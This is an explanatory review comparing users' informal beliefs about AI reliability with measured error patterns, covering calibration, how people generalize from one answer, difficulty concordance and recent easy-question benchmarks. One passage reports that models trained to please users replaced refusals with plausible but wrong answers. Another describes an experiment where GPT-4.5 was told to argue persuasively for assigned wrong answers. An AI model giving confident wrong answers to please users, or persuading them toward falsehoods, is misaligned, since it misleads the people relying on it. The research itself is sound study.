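# Users' folk theories of AI reliability compared with measured failure patterns

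## What folk theories of AI reliability are and how they can be tested

Researchers who study how people use computers use the term "folk theories" for informal beliefs about how a system works and when it fails. People who use AI assistants such as ChatGPT form these beliefs from a handful of bad answers, a news story, or something a colleague said. One user might believe that a chatbot is reliable for grammar but not for dates, while another thinks it makes more mistakes when the question is long. These beliefs affect what people check. For example, a user who thinks the tool is bad at dates will look up the dates and accept the rest.

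The word "folk" refers to the kind of explanation, whatever the person's education. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, finds folk theories among researchers and policymakers as well as lay users, often alongside a technical account of the same system. Lin's examples are slogans such as "just autocomplete", applied to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. This slogan is partly true, because developers do train the underlying model to predict the next piece of a text. The mistake is to treat it as a description of the finished product, which further training has reshaped and which may also search the web or run programs.

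A mental model is the set of expectations a person uses to predict what a system will do, so it usually contains many folk theories. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, criticize researchers for often using the two terms interchangeably. To show the harm one wrong belief can do, they describe a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore, a list of files for version-control software to skip. The agent can read them, so sensitive data may go to an outside company.

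A failure distribution is how a system's failures are spread across kinds of task, kinds of user, and time. A failure pattern is a describable kind of task on which the system fails unusually often. Suppose two chatbots each get 20 out of 100 questions wrong. The first chatbot's errors have no visible order, while the second gets every question that asks for an exact word count wrong and all the others right. Both are 80% accurate, but a user who has noticed the second chatbot's problem needs to check only 20 answers, while a user of the first can't tell which answers to check. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper on teams of people and AI, also distinguishes overall accuracy from the pattern of errors, and says that little earlier research had compared different patterns.

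### From thermostats and news feeds to chatbots

Researchers were studying folk theories about machines before chatbots existed. Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious* describes a 1986 study of how people understood their home thermostats. Some held the "feedback theory", that the thermostat switches the heating on and off to hold a temperature. Others held a "valve theory", that the dial works like a tap and a higher setting sends more heat. Someone who believes the valve theory may turn the dial to maximum in a cold house, but an ordinary on-off furnace won't warm it any faster.

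Interest in folk theories revived with social media, because companies rank the posts in a feed by rules they do not publish. For the 2016 study *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, researchers interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them alternative versions of their feeds. They collected ten folk theories and found that users made plans that depended on them. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for Facebook's and Twitter's feeds from 3,375 people, then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding answers that go together, to derive the underlying theories. The metaphors in this literature range from "rational assistant" to "corporate black box", according to *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020).

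None of this work could establish whether the users were right. In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) had 28 young people arrange cards to show how they thought their feed determined who saw their posts. The interviewers told them that there were no wrong answers and that the researchers had no accurate model to compare theirs with. DeVito and colleagues treated this as a strength. In their account, a folk theory is good enough if it helps its holder reach a goal, whether or not it is correct.

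Researchers then applied the same methods to generative AI. Di Lodovico (2025), in *How do people develop folk theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?*, interviewed 20 people about the image generator Stable Diffusion and found that they ascribed various "mental states" to it. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, ran focus groups on chatbots. Wang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, interviewed 21 people about chatbots and the services connected to them. Participants had a simpler and more consistent picture of third-party systems such as ChatGPT than of first-party systems such as Google's Gemini, and they trusted the third-party systems more. This is slightly worrying because their simpler picture may be inaccurate.

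*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviews 88 studies and finds that the field splits by purpose. Some studies evaluate what people understand about one particular system, while others draw out lay theories about AI as a class. The difference matters for testing because a general belief such as "AI makes things up" can be compared with a failure rate only after someone specifies the product, the version and the kind of question.

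Folk theories about chatbots are easier to test than those about news feeds because many chatbot answers are plainly right or wrong. In the interview protocol from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants thought aloud while asking ChatGPT three questions with known answers, and rated their confidence in their final answers. The interviewer also asked how they thought ChatGPT generates its responses. This gives researchers the belief, the confidence and the correct answer in the same session. Asking during the task also helps because people's ideas change. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) describes users switching between treating a chatbot as an instrument and as something like a person, depending on which risk they are trying to manage.

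### The separate claims inside one belief

A familiar complaint about an AI tool is, "It gets references wrong a lot because it only guesses words, and it used to be better." The complaint contains four claims, about how often the tool fails, on which tasks, why, and whether it is getting worse. Any of them can be true while the others are false, and each needs a different record to test it.

Surveys often ask how frequently AI makes mistakes, but an answer like "sometimes" is too vague to test. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said rarely and 2% said never. "Sometimes" could mean one bad answer in five or one in two hundred. A test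 needs a numerical estimate from the user and a sample of that user's own questions, with every answer marked right or wrong. The sample has to include the right answers because an error rate can't be calculated from failures alone.

In the same survey, 21% of respondents thought that AI often gets facts wrong, while 30% thought it never makes typos or grammatical errors. Testing whether a system does worse on one kind of task means trying it many times on several kinds and comparing the error rates, because one memorable failure is weak evidence. The results also go out of date. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that the line between what these models can and cannot do is invisible and keeps moving. The success rate they cite on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, illustrates this. It was under 2% for models released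 in 2024, but later models soon exceeded it, so a user's belief based on the earlier models would now be out of date.

A claim about causes is harder to test because counting right and wrong answers cannot settle it. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents did not check the system's results "because it has access to the entire internet". To test that claim, a researcher must either examine what the system did to produce the answer, for example in a log of its searches, or change the supposed cause and see whether the failures change. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* describes a design of this kind, in which researchers compared people's explanations of a car's actions with the true reasons and tested how well people could predict what the car would do in altered circumstances.

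A mistaken explanation can still lead to a useful habit. For example, someone may wrongly think that a chatbot invents references out of laziness, and therefore sensibly look up every reference it gives. This is an example of DeVito and colleagues' "good enough" theory, and a reason to score people's predictions separately from their explanations.

To test a belief that the tool has got worse, researchers must put the same questions to versions of the system from different dates and mark the answers by the same rule. Users' memories are a poor substitute because users change too. Another respondent to the survey used to check results and, after long use, had "become more trusting of its responses". The tool might have improved, or the user might only have become more relaxed. Conversely, a user who grows ambitious and asks harder questions may meet more failures from an unchanged system.

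### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between how often a user expects a system to be right and how often it is right. Discrimination is the ability to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones, whatever the overall rate. A user who knows the exact failure rate may still get little benefit from it if they can't tell which answers are wrong.

Suppose a tool gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and its user expects 80 to be right. Calibration is perfect. The user accordingly doubts 20 answers, but picks them by a hunch that has no connection with the truth. On average the doubts will fall like this:

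| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 64 | 16 |
| User doubts | 16 | 4 |

Of the accepted answers, 64 in 80 are right, and of the doubted answers, 16 in 20 are right. Both rates are 80%, so the user's doubts do not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and discrimination is zero. One way to measure discrimination is to subtract the share of right answers that the user doubts from the share of wrong answers that the user doubts, which here is 20% minus 20%. A user who doubted exactly the 20 wrong answers would score 100%. A user whose 20 doubts all fell on right answers would score minus 25%, which is worse than the score of about zero expected from doubting answers at random.

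When people rate their confidence on a scale, researchers often use a related measure: the chance that a randomly drawn right answer received more confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A score of 50% means the ratings do not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A stricter form of calibration compares expectation with outcome at each level of confidence. But a user who says "80% sure" about every answer passes this stricter test if 80% of the answers are right, even though they cannot tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

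A user can also be poorly calibrated but separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Suppose a pessimistic user gives 60% confidence to each of 80 right answers and 40% to each of 20 wrong ones. This user expects only 56 right answers.

Overreliance means accepting or using AI output that is wrong, as the user in the table does with 16 answers. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* traces this kind of inappropriate reliance to incomplete or incorrect mental models. If the user became more suspicious and doubted a random half of all answers, overreliance would fall from 16 wrong answers to 10, but the number of right answers doubted would rise from 16 to 40. To reduce overreliance without doubting more right answers, the user needs a mental model that better distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

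This may be why general warnings are unpopular. Kelley and colleagues showed respondents sample notices of the kind that appear beside AI output. Respondents disliked being told that AI makes mistakes, which most of them already believed, and preferred instructions to verify the result. When asked what else they wanted to know, one respondent asked for a failure pattern: "What categories are more reliable?"

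### Records of failure and their biases

A perfect test of a folk theory would use a record of every answer a system gave to every user, with each answer marked right or wrong. Nobody has a record this complete, and what the existing records leave out is rarely random.

Benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions with known answers, come closest to giving a proper failure rate. Researchers can also rerun them on later versions, so they suit claims about particular tasks and claims that a system has got worse. The choice of questions introduces bias, because test makers want answers that are easy to mark and problems that current systems still fail, neither of which resembles ordinary use. Published questions can also leak into training data and inflate the score.

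Test results also depend on exactly what is tested. Lin wants evaluators to state the prompts, tools, memory and workflow behind each result, and cites a case from medicine. In a 2024 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4, then a leading model, scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI assessed each case independently before the AI combined their views, and the doctors scored 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources. The model's score alone would have been a poor guide to how doctors performed with it in either trial.

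Recorded work gets around some of this. Researchers capture people's screens or files as they do real jobs with AI, so they can see whether the person caught the error and what happened next. Such studies are expensive and therefore small, and people who know that someone is watching may check more carefully than usual. (Surveys do not fill the gap. Three quarters of those who answered Kelley and colleagues' question about checking said that they check AI results at least sometimes, but that is what people say they do.)

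Collections of chat logs such as WildChat contain very large numbers of real conversations. No human team can read them all, so researchers usually have a second AI model label which conversations failed. The labelling model may miss the same errors as the model it is marking, especially if both lack the same fact. It also has access only to the conversation. A user might thank the model for a figure, paste it into a spreadsheet and discover a week later that it was wrong, and the log would not record that discovery.

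Folk theories themselves bias logs and recorded work in a subtler way. People who believe that a chatbot cannot do arithmetic do not ask it to, so the records will show few arithmetic failures, whatever the real failure rate, and few of the successes that might have changed their minds.

A company publishes an incident report only if it notices the event, judges it serious and decides to disclose it, so these reports lean towards dramatic failures and provide almost no information about everyday error rates. They can also make a more candid company look more dangerous than its peers. They are useful for explaining causes, because the company can inspect its own system in ways that outsiders cannot.

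Court records are similarly skewed towards harm that somebody cared enough to pursue. Lin mentions *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's misinformation, and *Mata v. Avianca*, which exposed invented case citations in a court filing. Invented citations are very easy to catch because the opposing lawyer has every reason to look them up and the case either exists or does not. A slight misdescription of a real case's reasoning is much harder to spot. The count of such incidents may also rise simply because judges have learned to look for them, so a growing number of cases is weak evidence that the tools are getting worse.

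In blind votes, people compare two answers without knowing which model wrote which, and pick the one they prefer. Hiding the names removes the influence of reputation more cleanly than any other record here. Votes on a frozen model, one that does not change after release, also help check claims that it has got worse. But a voter who does not know the right answer can only judge how good each one looks, so a confident, well-organised mistake may well win.

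## Predicting the next answer from the last one

People often try a chatbot on a question or two before deciding whether to trust it with a job. If it explains an awkward tax rule correctly, they may let it fill in the rest of the return. The folk theory behind this is that success on one question shows ability on related ones. Benchmarks are better for testing this belief than the other records are, because researchers can give the same model two related questions and mark both answers.

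A person's answer to one question is usually a good guide to their answer to the next. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this is because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong the same way, so a teacher can find the mistake with a couple of questions. Exams depend on misunderstandings being this limited. If a language model can go wrong in ways that no person would, passing an exam is much weaker evidence of what it will do next.

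Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. But even when they had defined a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time at writing an example of it and 40% of the time at editing one. They misjudged whether an example fitted the concept a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then produced words that didn't rhyme. Comparing the models with people on this basis is probably a little generous to people, since it assumes that anyone who can define a concept can also use it, and some students can't.

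Researchers are prone to the same inference. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on using language models to simulate people in behavioural studies, warns that when a model resembles people on one task, researchers may expect it to generalize to related tasks as a person would.

### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, found a way to measure this habit. They begin with a person's belief that a model *f* will answer a question *x* correctly, a number between 0 and 1 that they write as b(x | f). The person then sees how the model answered a different question, x′, and may revise the belief. The revised belief is b(x | x′, f), and the rule that produces it is the human generalization function. The change in belief is simply the difference:

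Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

Suppose a user thinks a model has a 60% chance of getting a question about metabolism right, then sees it fail a chemistry question and lowers the estimate to 45%, a change of minus 15 percentage points. If the model had failed a question about a television sitcom instead, the user might well have kept the estimate at 60%.

These beliefs matter because people use them to decide what to give the model. An ordinary benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of questions:

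Σ p(x) · t(x, f(x))

Here t is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p(x) is question x's share of the test. Vafa and colleagues replace p(x) with h(x | f), question x's share of the questions people choose to give model f. While p(x) is the same for every model, h(x | f) can differ between models because people choose their questions after seeing the model at work.

This change means that a more capable model can do worse in use than a less capable one. Suppose model A correctly answers every question that model B does, and some that B doesn't. A then scores at least as well as B on any fixed test. But if A gets at least one question wrong and B gets at least one right, B does better in use under some pattern of human choices. The proof has people give A only a question it fails and B only a question it can answer. This shows that the reversal is possible, but not whether real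 people choose nearly that badly.

### What people infer from one answer

To find out how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues ran a survey on Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. Each respondent saw a question, estimated how likely a large language model was to get it right, then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise the estimate. The survey didn't name a model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks: 57 from MMLU, which covers school, university and professional subjects, and 22 from BIG-Bench Hard, a set chosen to be difficult for language models. Each respondent made 15 such pairs of estimates, and the researchers ended up with 18,972 judgments.

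Most pairs of questions drawn at random didn't change anyone's beliefs, which means people don't treat every success as evidence about everything. It also made random pairs an inefficient way to study generalization, so the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to identify pairs that would probably change beliefs, and used more of those pairs in the next stage. The finished collection therefore contains far more belief changes than random pairs would have produced, and it can't be used to estimate how often people revise their beliefs in ordinary use.

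Vafa and colleagues then tested how predictable the revisions were. They gave several language models the text of both questions, told them whether the first answer was right, and asked them to predict whether people would change their belief. They compared the predictions with the majority view on 492 new pairs, each with at least eight human judgments. The scores below measure how well each predictor separated the pairs that changed people's beliefs from the rest. Random guessing would score 50%.

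| What made the prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| A simple rule using only whether the first answer was right | 60% |
| The same rule, plus whether both questions came from one task | 69% |
| GPT-4, given ten examples | 64% |
| Llama-2 (13B), trained on the survey | 79% |
| BERT, trained on the survey | 81% |

BERT's lead over GPT-4 is not very surprising, because BERT learned from thousands of judgments and GPT-4 saw ten. The more useful result is that a program can predict people's revisions fairly well from the questions, because people generalize by some shared sense of which questions belong together.

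People also seem to react more to failure than to success. On 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average chance of revision of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. One respondent explained, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question." Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found a similar pattern in lab experiments, where people took an AI's failure on a task that humans find easy as strong evidence about its overall performance. These findings don't establish whether models actually fail more on tasks that people find harder, a property known as difficulty concordance.

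### Why a more capable model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. The weaker one can do only arithmetic. The stronger one can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. To put invented numbers on this, suppose a user has 100 questions and saves £1 for each right answer: 40 in arithmetic, 20 in single-variable calculus and 40 in multivariable calculus. The user tries each model on one multivariable question. The weaker model fails, so the user gives it only the arithmetic. The stronger model succeeds, so the user decides that it can do maths and gives it all 100 questions.

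| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions given to it | 40 | 100 |
| Right answers | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 20 |
| Net value if a mistake costs £1 | £40 | £60 |
| Net value if a mistake costs £10 | £40 | −£120 |

Once a mistake costs more than £2, the weaker model is worth more to this user than the stronger one, even though the stronger one can answer every question the weaker one can. A user who knew about the gap would get 80 right answers and no wrong ones from the stronger model, so the whole loss comes from the mistaken inference.

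To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers scored eight of them. The score rewards confidence in answers that turn out right and doubt about answers that turn out wrong. If b is the user's belief that the model will answer correctly, a right answer scores b and a wrong one scores α(1 − b), where α is the weight on mistakes. The researchers average this over question pairs and divide by the maximum possible score. A larger α corresponds to more caution. If a mistake does α times as much harm as a right answer does good, using the model is worthwhile only when b is above α/(1 + α). When α is 1, this means using the model whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, and when α is 99, it means waiting until one is 99% sure.

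Four of the eight models show the pattern:

| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% and 90% levels and worst at 99%, while Alpaca, a small and rather weak model, went from last to first.

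This reversal is evidence of misplaced confidence, but it doesn't show that anyone would have been better off with Alpaca. The gap between first and last place at the 99% level is only 0.013, and it rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The beliefs were BERT's estimates of what people would think, and no one used the models for real work. With a weight of 99 on mistakes, the score is almost entirely the average doubt about wrong answers, and dividing by the maximum removes any reward for making fewer of them. The simulated users had a little over 60% confidence in every model's wrong answers, and slightly more in GPT-4's than in Alpaca's. One likely reason is that GPT-4 more often got the first question right, which raised expectations for the second even when it went on to get that one wrong.

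The individual failures are more persuasive. Llama-2 (70B) correctly calculated an economic quantity, the marginal propensity to consume, but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It correctly identified which footballer was playing in which position after a series of swaps, but failed a puzzle with almost the same wording. It answered correctly when asked what Hume thought morality was based on, but incorrectly when asked which of two short scenarios was clearly immoral. In each case, seeing the first answer made people more confident that the second would be correct.

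Vafa and colleagues also tested whether people predict each other better than they predict AI systems, using high-school chemistry questions and short logic puzzles. Respondents knew that the answers they saw came from either AI systems or people, but not which. When they were confident that the next answer would be right, humans usually did better than AI systems, and when they expected a wrong answer, humans failed more often. The link between respondents' confidence and the actual result was much less clear for the AI systems. This fits the idea that people apply a rule suited to humans, though the human answers came from only 15 people and covered only two kinds of question.

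No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. All eight models it scored are now obsolete, so its scores don't show how often a current model would surprise its users. The survey of people's inferences may be less dated, because it never named a model, but Vafa and colleagues expected those inferences to change as people became more familiar with the technology. They also proposed judging a model by how reliably people can infer where it will succeed, which developers could in principle train for.

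### One general ability or several

A user who generalizes too freely may be picturing a single intelligence behind all the answers. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, tested for this with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In simple form, the model is:

expected score = f(ability − difficulty)

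The function f turns the difference between ability and difficulty into a number of right answers. In Kelly and colleagues' version, a student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance on each question, or about 6 out of 12. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, or about 9 out of 12. The researchers fitted the same equation to people's guesses about another party's score to estimate the ability people *believed* that party had.

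In January 2023, the researchers had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an "AI system". Two thirds of them then learned both true scores. The AI systems were models such as UnifiedQA and versions of GPT-3. For each topic, the researchers picked a model whose accuracy was close to that of the human it was paired with, so any difference in how participants saw the two came mostly from their own beliefs rather than from actual performance.

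Without feedback, participants expected the AI to beat them by 3 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Feedback narrowed the gap, but after 16 sets they still rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 questions above an equally accurate person.

Participants noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others, and a statistical model with four separate abilities fitted their guesses better than a model with one. But they thought these abilities were much more closely linked in an AI than in a person, even after seeing the true scores, which showed no such difference. With the less accurate AI, for example, their first guesses for maths and video games were too low on average. After one round of disappointing results, they still lowered their guesses for all four topics, because poor scores in some topics made them think less of the AI's ability in the others.

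These were trivia questions and very early models, only weeks after ChatGPT's release. The more recent *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) had 240 people use one simulated assistant for three unrelated jobs. A script fixed its accuracy at 30% for spotting grammar errors, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each job, in varying order. On each trial they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer.

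Participants carried their opinion of the assistant from one job to the next. Someone who finished a job with 10 points more confidence in the AI began the following one with 3 to 4 points more. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational, arguing that a rational user would start afresh on an unrelated task. That seems a bit strict, since a person who knows nothing about an assistant's travel planning could reasonably take how well it handles grammar as weak evidence of its general quality. The carry-over was still misleading here, because the script set the three accuracy levels independently.

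Within each job, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. The researchers based the expected revision partly on participants' own estimates, given at the start, of how far one right or wrong answer would move them. Suppose that, by these estimates, a user holds a 70% belief as firmly as if it rested on nine earlier results. One wrong answer should then lower it by 0.7/10, or 7 percentage points, but the typical participant would have lowered it by about 3.5. A wrong first impression from one task can therefore last through a fair number of results from the next. Because the assistant was a script, the experiment provides evidence about users but not about how uneven real models are.

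Participants in that study always learned the right answer, but people who ask a chatbot for help often don't. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied whether participants learned it. Participants discussed a series of reasoning questions with an AI adviser that had been right every time, half the time or never. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently right adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback to reveal the adviser's mistakes, they followed the consistently right adviser 38% of the time and the consistently wrong one 48%, and the researchers found no benefit from a good record.

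Jones and colleagues also compared AI advisers with human ones, this time with feedback. Participants followed the AI 83% of the time and the humans 65%, and a good record increased their reliance on the AI more than on the humans. This is consistent with Kelly and colleagues' finding, since people who assume an adviser has one general ability will infer more from each success. But the errors in these experiments were artificial. In the first, for instance, the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to argue as persuasively as it could for whichever answer they assigned, right or wrong.

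### Expecting an AI to choose as people do

People also use themselves as a guide when predicting what a model will choose where there is no right answer. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment from January 2025 that shows how strongly people rely on human behaviour when they make such predictions. Because the experiment concerns choices rather than errors, it doesn't show whether people foresee a model's mistakes.

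The 300 participants first made nine decisions for small sums of money, such as how much to gamble or how much to give a stranger. They then predicted GPT-4o's average choice in each of the same situations when it acted for a human user. Accurate predictions earned a bonus. For each decision, He and colleagues calculated an index from three averages: the participants' predictions (P), the AI's choices (Y) and the participants' own choices (X).

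index = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

The index is 0 if the predictions match what people chose, 1 if they match what the AI chose, and 0.5 if they are halfway between. In one task, participants had 100 tokens and could give some away. They gave 27.3 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 31.7, but it gave 48.9. The prediction was 17.3 tokens away from GPT-4o's choice and only 4.4 away from the human choice, so the index is about 0.20. This was the highest of the nine values, and the lowest was 0.08.

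Individual participants also projected their own tastes onto GPT-4o. In the same task, someone who gave 10 tokens more than average predicted that it would give about 3.5 tokens more. There was no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI predicted its choices better.

In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the study with 300 new participants, who predicted other people's choices instead of GPT-4o's. They projected their own tastes about as strongly as the earlier participants had, but their average predictions were much more accurate. Projection works better on people because people resemble each other more than GPT-4o resembled them. A newer model might match human choices more or less closely than GPT-4o did, which would change the index.

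He and colleagues also show mathematically that a user with this bias can end up worse off when the AI improves, much as the user in the calculus example does with the stronger model. Suppose an AI's choices miss what the user wants by 51 units, but the user perceives only a fifth of that, or 10.2. The user's own rough guess would miss by 10, so the user keeps the decision. If a better version misses by 49, the user perceives a miss of 9.8 and hands the decision over. The decision then misses by 49 instead of 10.

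## Expecting AI to fail where people do

People often hold the folk theory that AI is safe on easy tasks and risky on hard ones. Someone using a chatbot for paperwork might let it add up receipts unchecked, but check its answer to a tax question that would take an accountant an hour. The theory works well enough with colleagues, since anyone who can answer the tax question can presumably add up receipts too.

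The theory assumes that models fail more often on tasks people find harder, a pattern called difficulty concordance, and that easy tasks are safe to leave unchecked. But a system can have high concordance and still fail too often on easy tasks to be trusted on them without checking. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of easy questions wrong, 20% of medium ones and 60% of hard ones. A user asks it 300 easy questions, 100 medium ones and 50 hard ones, and checks only the answers to the hard ones. The user can catch 30 mistakes but will miss 35, including 15 on easy questions.

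Researchers often call the uneven boundary of what AI can do the "jagged frontier", a phrase from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023). In the paper's experiment, GPT-4 helped management consultants with 18 ordinary consulting tasks. On another task, which the researchers picked because it lay outside GPT-4's abilities, consultants with the AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Tasks on either side of the frontier can seem about equally difficult, so the consultants had little warning.

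### What difficulty predicted in 2024

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested both parts of the theory in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They used successive versions of OpenAI's GPT (up to GPT-4), Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, an open model from an international research group. All are now obsolete. They chose five kinds of task and found a feature of each that makes it harder for people.

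| Task | What the model had to do | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers | How many times the sum requires carrying a digit |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word | Number of letters |
| Local geography | Name a city near a given place | How little known the city is |
| Science | Answer questions from basic to graduate level | How hard people expect the question to be |
| Transformations | Rearrange or extract information | Length of the text and how much of it must change |

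Carries and letters are not comparable units, so the researchers also asked people about the difficulty of sample questions. They used the answers to rate every question from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail it. This let them plot a model's errors against human difficulty for all five tasks.

The models generally did better on questions that people found easier, so the folk theory was partly right. But even the largest models made errors at every level of difficulty. Newer versions had improved mostly on the harder questions while still making mistakes on easy ones, which is not how people would expect a student to improve.

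The researchers also counted how often each model avoided a question, for example by saying that it did not know. Early models did this often. Later ones, which developers had trained to follow instructions and please users, usually gave an answer, and many of the answers that replaced refusals were wrong but plausible. As questions got harder, avoidance rarely rose faster than errors did, so users got little warning from the model that a question was too hard for it.

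To test sensitivity to wording, Zhou and colleagues phrased each question in 15 natural ways. Later models gave more consistent results than earlier ones, though some variation remained at every level of difficulty. They also found that a phrasing that worked well for hard questions could produce more errors on easy ones. Someone who tunes a prompt on hard questions, assuming the model will get the easy ones right, could cause more errors on the easy ones.

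In a separate part of the study, people judged whether the models' answers were right. They accepted wrong answers about 10% to 40% of the time, on easy questions as well as hard ones. They caught nearly all the errors only in simple sums and many of the anagrams, because anyone can check those quickly. This is the more damaging result for the folk theory, because it suggests that even users who check the easy answers will miss some errors.

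The paper's title is open to challenge, though, because GPT-4 gave more right answers than its predecessors, and many people would call that more reliable. Zhou and colleagues' claim depends on defining reliability as a user's ability to tell where errors will fall. By that standard, a model that answers 60 questions correctly and refuses 40 is better than one that answers 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. That seems right for drug doses but probably not for crossword clues. The models also had no calculator in the tests, so the addition results are weak evidence about a modern chatbot that can run a program to add two numbers.

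Accuracy can also hide sensitivity to wording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) sorts questions by how a model does when the wording changes. A question is "reliable" if the model gets every version right, "absent" if it gets every version wrong, and "brittle" if the result depends on the wording. A model that gets each of 100 questions right in four wordings out of five is 80% accurate, but all 100 questions are brittle, so it can get any of them wrong, even the easy ones.

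### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, provides the best current evidence about easy questions. It contains 544 short questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. (This is a different Kelly from the one who led the trivia experiments.) One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

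The researchers collected social-media posts about silly AI mistakes to decide which skills to test, then wrote new questions for each skill. A question had to be simple to explain, easy for ordinary people, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The researchers then wrote three close variants of each question they kept, which gave 136 families of four.

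The study scored 18 models in two ways. The ordinary score is the share of questions a model gets right on a single try. The strict score counts a family of four questions as passed only if the model answers each one correctly on all four tries, so one mistake in 16 answers fails the family. The five best models got 96% to 98% on the ordinary score but averaged 85.8% on the strict one. Given several tries, all five could produce a right answer in every family, so their mistakes came more from inconsistency than from a complete lack of the skill.

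Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, gives scores for individual models:

| Model | Families with all 16 answers right |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 models | 18.6% |

Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. If its errors were spread randomly across questions and tries, it would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families (0.978^16). It did so in 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families. This is encouraging for users, because concentrated errors may form a pattern that someone can describe and learn.

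Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions (316 of 544) included images. The visual errors included misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Letting a model reason for longer before answering helped much less with images than with text.

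People are not perfect at these questions either. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models' ordinary scores. Even that figure slightly overstates how well people do, because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of four raters answered correctly. The raters answered only once, so their strict score is unknown. If they had to count steaming mugs 16 times, they might well make a mistake at least once.

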